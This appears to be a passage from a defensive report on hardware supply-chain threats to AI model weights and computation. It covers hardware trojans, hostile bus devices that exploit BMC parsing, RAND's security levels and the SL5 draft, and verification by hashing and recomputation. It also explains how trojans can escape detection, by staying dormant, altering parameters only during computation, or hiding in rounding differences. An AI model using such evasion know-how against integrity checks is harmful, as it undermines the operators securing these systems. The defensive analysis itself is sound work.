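Erasing a drive, reinstalling firmware, attesting a server and encrypting a model in use all depend on the server's own circuits. If someone has changed those circuits or added others, an operator can carry out every step correctly and still pass a compromised machine to the next tenant.

### Why a reset cannot repair hardware

A reset clears working memory, and reflashing replaces stored firmware. Neither changes a circuit.

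| What is wrong | Why a reset or reflash fails | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware trojan (a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made during design or manufacture) | The new firmware runs on the same altered circuits | Replacing the chip |
| Counterfeit component | It may report a successful update without making one, or have different circuits from the original | Replacing it with a part of known origin |
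| Device added to an internal bus | It has its own memory, and the operator's tools may not list it | Finding and removing it |
| Subverted root of trust | It can approve malicious firmware and sign a report that everything is in order | Replacing it and registering the new one's identity |

The root of trust is the worst of these components to have compromised, because every other check starts from it. A compromised root of trust could run malicious code while signing a report that contains the hash of the approved code. Reading the server's flash chip with an external device might not reveal this, since the flash could hold the correct firmware while the malicious code stays inside the security chip.

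### A bus that trusts whatever is connected

On the internal bus that links the BMC to a server's other parts, being connected is the only credential the BMC checks, according to Moore. An exchange works roughly like this:

1. The BMC asks each part on the bus to describe itself.
2. The part sends back a description, which includes the length of the data and the number of items in it.
3. The BMC uses those numbers to read the rest of the reply.

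A hostile part can give false numbers in its replies. Moore reports that the BMC software that reads these replies can run past the end of the memory set aside for them, an error that attackers often use to run their own code.

A hostile part can compromise a BMC again even after an operator rewrites the BMC's flash from outside, which is the strongest repair available for firmware. When the server restarts, the BMC requests a description from every part, and the hostile part sends the same reply that compromised it before. The operator has to remove the part or fix the software that reads the reply. Moore's examples of such a part include a second-hand riser (a small board that holds expansion cards) and a network card with a flaw in its own firmware. None of the real attacks he lists came in this way.

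The SPDM protocol could close much of this gap if the BMC required a certificate from a part before reading anything else from it. However, simple parts such as risers may lack the root of trust needed to provide one. A certificate also identifies a part's maker, but a genuine part can still contain a change made at the factory.

### From laboratory trojans to disputed reports

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) showed that a hardware trojan can make a network that reads handwritten digits give an answer of the attacker's choice when it receives a particular input. The trojan altered an average of 0.03 per cent of the neurons in one layer of the seven-layer network. The change did not show in the network's results on the ordinary test images.

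*Evil from Within* (2023) describes a trojan in a commercial neural-network accelerator from Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips. The trojan changes a few of the model's parameters inside the hardware during computation. It leaves the stored model unaltered, so inspecting that model does not reveal the change. The researchers accept that an attacker would need unusual access, but expect well-organised groups to be capable of the attack.

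Both results fall far short of an attack on a frontier model. A data-centre GPU is far more complex than these accelerators and runs many different programs, so a trojan would have to recognise the right model and find the right numbers among trillions. No public report appears to document a trojan in a data-centre GPU.

States are known to have interfered with the supply of other equipment. RAND, a US research organisation, gives the example of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the company, and its machines gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment on its way to customers, adding implants and sending it on. These cases show that states will buy a supplier or intercept shipments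 to reach a valuable target, and that a supplier's good reputation does not prove its hardware is uncompromised.

Counterfeits are common, but most are made for profit. In 2020 the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit Cisco network switches and found that they bypassed the check on the switch's software, but it found no backdoor. Even so, a buyer who fails to notice a counterfeit made for profit would probably also miss one made for spying.

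The evidence for secret chips on server motherboards is much weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on boards made by Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple, Amazon and other companies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. RAND (2024) includes Chinese tampering with server hardware among its examples of supply-chain attacks, but qualifies it with "allegedly". The technique is feasible, but the story is a poor basis for estimating how often such attacks happen.

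### RAND's security levels

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL2 professionals who attack easy targets. Altered hardware becomes a serious concern from SL3.

| Level | Attackers | Measures that concern hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Buy from reviewed, reputable suppliers; keep weights on machines with no less secure use; search the premises for unauthorised devices |
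| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Audit the source code of all hardware; use confidential computing that resists physical attack; limit output with hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Make hardware in-house or buy it from an extremely reliable source; formally verify key components; inspect devices routinely; isolate the network completely |

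Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. It would expose a trojan in the design files that violated the specification, but not one that a factory added afterwards. RAND describes network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap in the auditing that SL4 requires.

Some of RAND's measures would limit the damage from an undiscovered implant. One of its options for SL5 caps the data leaving the isolated network at 50 GB a month. At that rate, copying out a 2 TB model would take 40 months. RAND advises assuming that a thief will store each weight in four bits instead of 16, which shrinks the model to 500 GB and the time to ten months. The cap helps protect the model from theft but not from sabotage, because a trojan that changes the model's answers doesn't have to send anything out. RAND's report covers only the theft of weights.

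RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

### What later proposals add

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. In its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. RAND names the goals for hardware in a few lines, while the draft sets out controls from chip design to use.

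The controls start with the supplier. A laboratory would keep a list of its suppliers, graded by how much harm each could do, and buy from approved manufacturers. Contracts would pass the same requirements down to subcontractors, and the laboratory would look into suppliers several steps up the supply chain. It would have to negotiate security features with chip makers while they are still designing the chip. Each accelerator would get an identity key during manufacture, stored where the server's other software cannot access it.

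Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests would check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Technicians would also inspect critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, before first use and periodically afterwards. X-rays can reveal an extra component on a board or the wrong chip inside a package, but probably not a small change among billions of transistors. A dormant trojan would also pass all three functional tests.

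Sampling also works badly against an attacker who alters only a few units. If ten GPUs in a delivery of 10,000 have implants, a random sample of 100 will miss all ten about nine times out of ten. Operators therefore need to check every unit, so the checks have to be quick. An operator can compare each server's parts with a signed list from the manufacturer and use identity keys to authenticate the parts that have them. A substituted GPU would fail, but a device that only reads traffic on a bus might never appear in the comparison.

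Tamper protection covers the time after manufacture. A seal can show that someone opened a server in transit, if the recipient knows what the seal should look like and the attacker could not copy it. The draft goes further and requires protection for the parts of an accelerator where data is unencrypted, which can include erasing the data when the chip detects an intrusion. This addresses the physical attacks that makers of protected hardware currently exclude from the protection they offer.

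If spare parts come from the same batch as the parts they replace, one compromised delivery can affect both. Thiergart and colleagues call for several suppliers where the market allows it. For links between sites, they require two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a backdoor in one does not expose the traffic. GPUs are harder to diversify, since one company's GPU will not fit in a server built for another's. An operator can still buy through separate distributors and keep spares from different production dates, but this would not protect against a trojan in the design itself.

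RAND's SL3 rule that machines holding weights must not be used for any less secure purpose in effect keeps them out of the general pool. A laboratory that buys these machines new, uses them only for sensitive work and destroys them at the end of their use avoids any changes that earlier tenants could have made. This does not protect against changes made at the factory, and the laboratory gives up the machines' resale value.

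### Cost and feasibility

RAND interviewed 32 experts, who disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Even if such attackers can't be kept out, an output limit would still slow the theft. The experts also disagreed about these limits, and some were convinced they would badly disrupt legitimate work.

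In-house hardware is probably the least realistic requirement. A laboratory that designs its own chip still depends on an outside factory and on other companies for memory, boards and power supplies. Thiergart and colleagues are more flexible than RAND here and accept other safeguards where there is no choice of supplier. They point out that the US government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

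IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that AI data centres depend on some components made in China, and urges governments to map this dependence and then end it. That could take years, and attackers can still intercept parts made in a friendly country while they are in transit.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Security features must be designed into a chip before production, so chips for 2028 need them early. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. To address the cost, they propose preparing the slow parts now and letting laboratories switch on the full regime within six months if they need it. IFP, a US think tank, instead proposes a national programme, with hardware security first on its list of needs.

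Public standards are at an early stage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* identifies gaps in existing standards on hardware and its supply chain. NIST has since drafted guidance for AI data centres that covers threats to the hardware supply chain, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. NIST (2026) published the agenda for a July workshop, which included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

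### Checking the weights

An operator who cannot prove that the hardware is clean can instead check the work it does. The simplest check is to compare the model file's hash with the approved value before loading. This does not detect changes made to the model on the way to the GPU or afterwards, as in Eclypsium's demonstration.

Hashing the weights again in GPU memory covers that gap. The operator loads the model once on a trusted machine, records the hash of each GPU's share, and has the GPUs in service recalculate it at intervals. The operator can't rely on the hash of the original file, because serving software often converts the weights to another format and splits them between GPUs. If a GPU can hash 100 GB per second, a 250 GB share takes 2.5 seconds, so an hourly check uses less than 0.1 per cent of the GPU's time.

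This check works only while the weights stay constant, so it suits a model that is answering queries, not one in training. It also misses altered code, as in the GPUBreach test that ruined a model's accuracy but left its weights intact. And it relies on the suspect GPU to read its own memory correctly. Even a correct reading would miss the trojan in *Evil from Within*, because it substitutes the parameters only during the calculation.

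### Repeating the calculation elsewhere

A known-answer test gives the hardware an input for which the operator already has the correct output. It takes little compute and finds chips that make frequent errors. The operator should change the inputs often and mix them with ordinary work, so that malicious hardware cannot detect the tests and return correct outputs only for them. The altered network that Clements and Lao built would pass unless a test input contained its trigger.

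Repeating real work on independent hardware is a stronger check. The operator picks steps at random, runs them again from the same starting point on another machine and compares the results. The two machines should come from different sources, because identical trojans could produce identical wrong answers. If an attacker has altered a fraction *f* of the steps and the operator samples *k* of them independently, the chance of finding at least one altered step is

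1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

For a training run of 100,000 steps, of which the operator repeats 1,000, the chances are:

| Altered steps | *f* | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 1% |

Repeating one step in 100 adds about 1 per cent to the computing bill, or $288,000 for the $28.8 million training run in the earlier example. To repeat a step, the operator also needs a checkpoint from just before it, which can take up 14 TB. Storage stays manageable if the operator repeats each sampled step promptly and then deletes the checkpoint.

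### When honest machines disagree

The formula assumes that the operator can recognise an altered step by comparing two results, but uncompromised machines can also give different answers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different types of GPU split up sums differently, so hashes of their results will rarely match.

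Forcing two GPUs of the same model to add in the same order can make their results identical, but the two may share a trojan. With GPUs from different makers, the operator has to accept small differences between their results, and an attacker can hide small changes among them. If the comparison recognises only half of the altered steps, the effective *f* is halved, and the 63 per cent chance in the table falls to 39 per cent.

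Small differences may also change which word a language model chooses when two are almost equally likely, and the rest of the answer then changes. It is better to give both machines the same text and compare the probabilities they calculate for each next word than to compare their answers. In training, the operator should compare single steps, because two runs can drift apart over thousands of steps even when neither machine is compromised.

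Faulty chips cause larger errors. Silent data corruption is a wrong result that the hardware does not report, and it often comes from a manufacturing defect. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. A mismatch is therefore more likely to be a fault than an attack. Rerunning the step several times on the same GPU and on others from its batch can help distinguish the two. A defect usually affects one unit and may be intermittent, whereas a trojan in the design should give the same wrong answer on every GPU of that type. In either case, the operator should take the GPU out of service.

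Rechecking a sample of queries is weakest against a backdoor that an attacker triggers rarely. Until the trigger arrives, the hardware makes no errors, so no amount of sampling will reveal the backdoor. If the attacker sends the trigger once and the operator rechecks one query in 1,000, the chance of catching the wrong answer is 0.1 per cent. An operator who keeps every input can rerun a query later on different hardware, but someone first has to suspect the answer.
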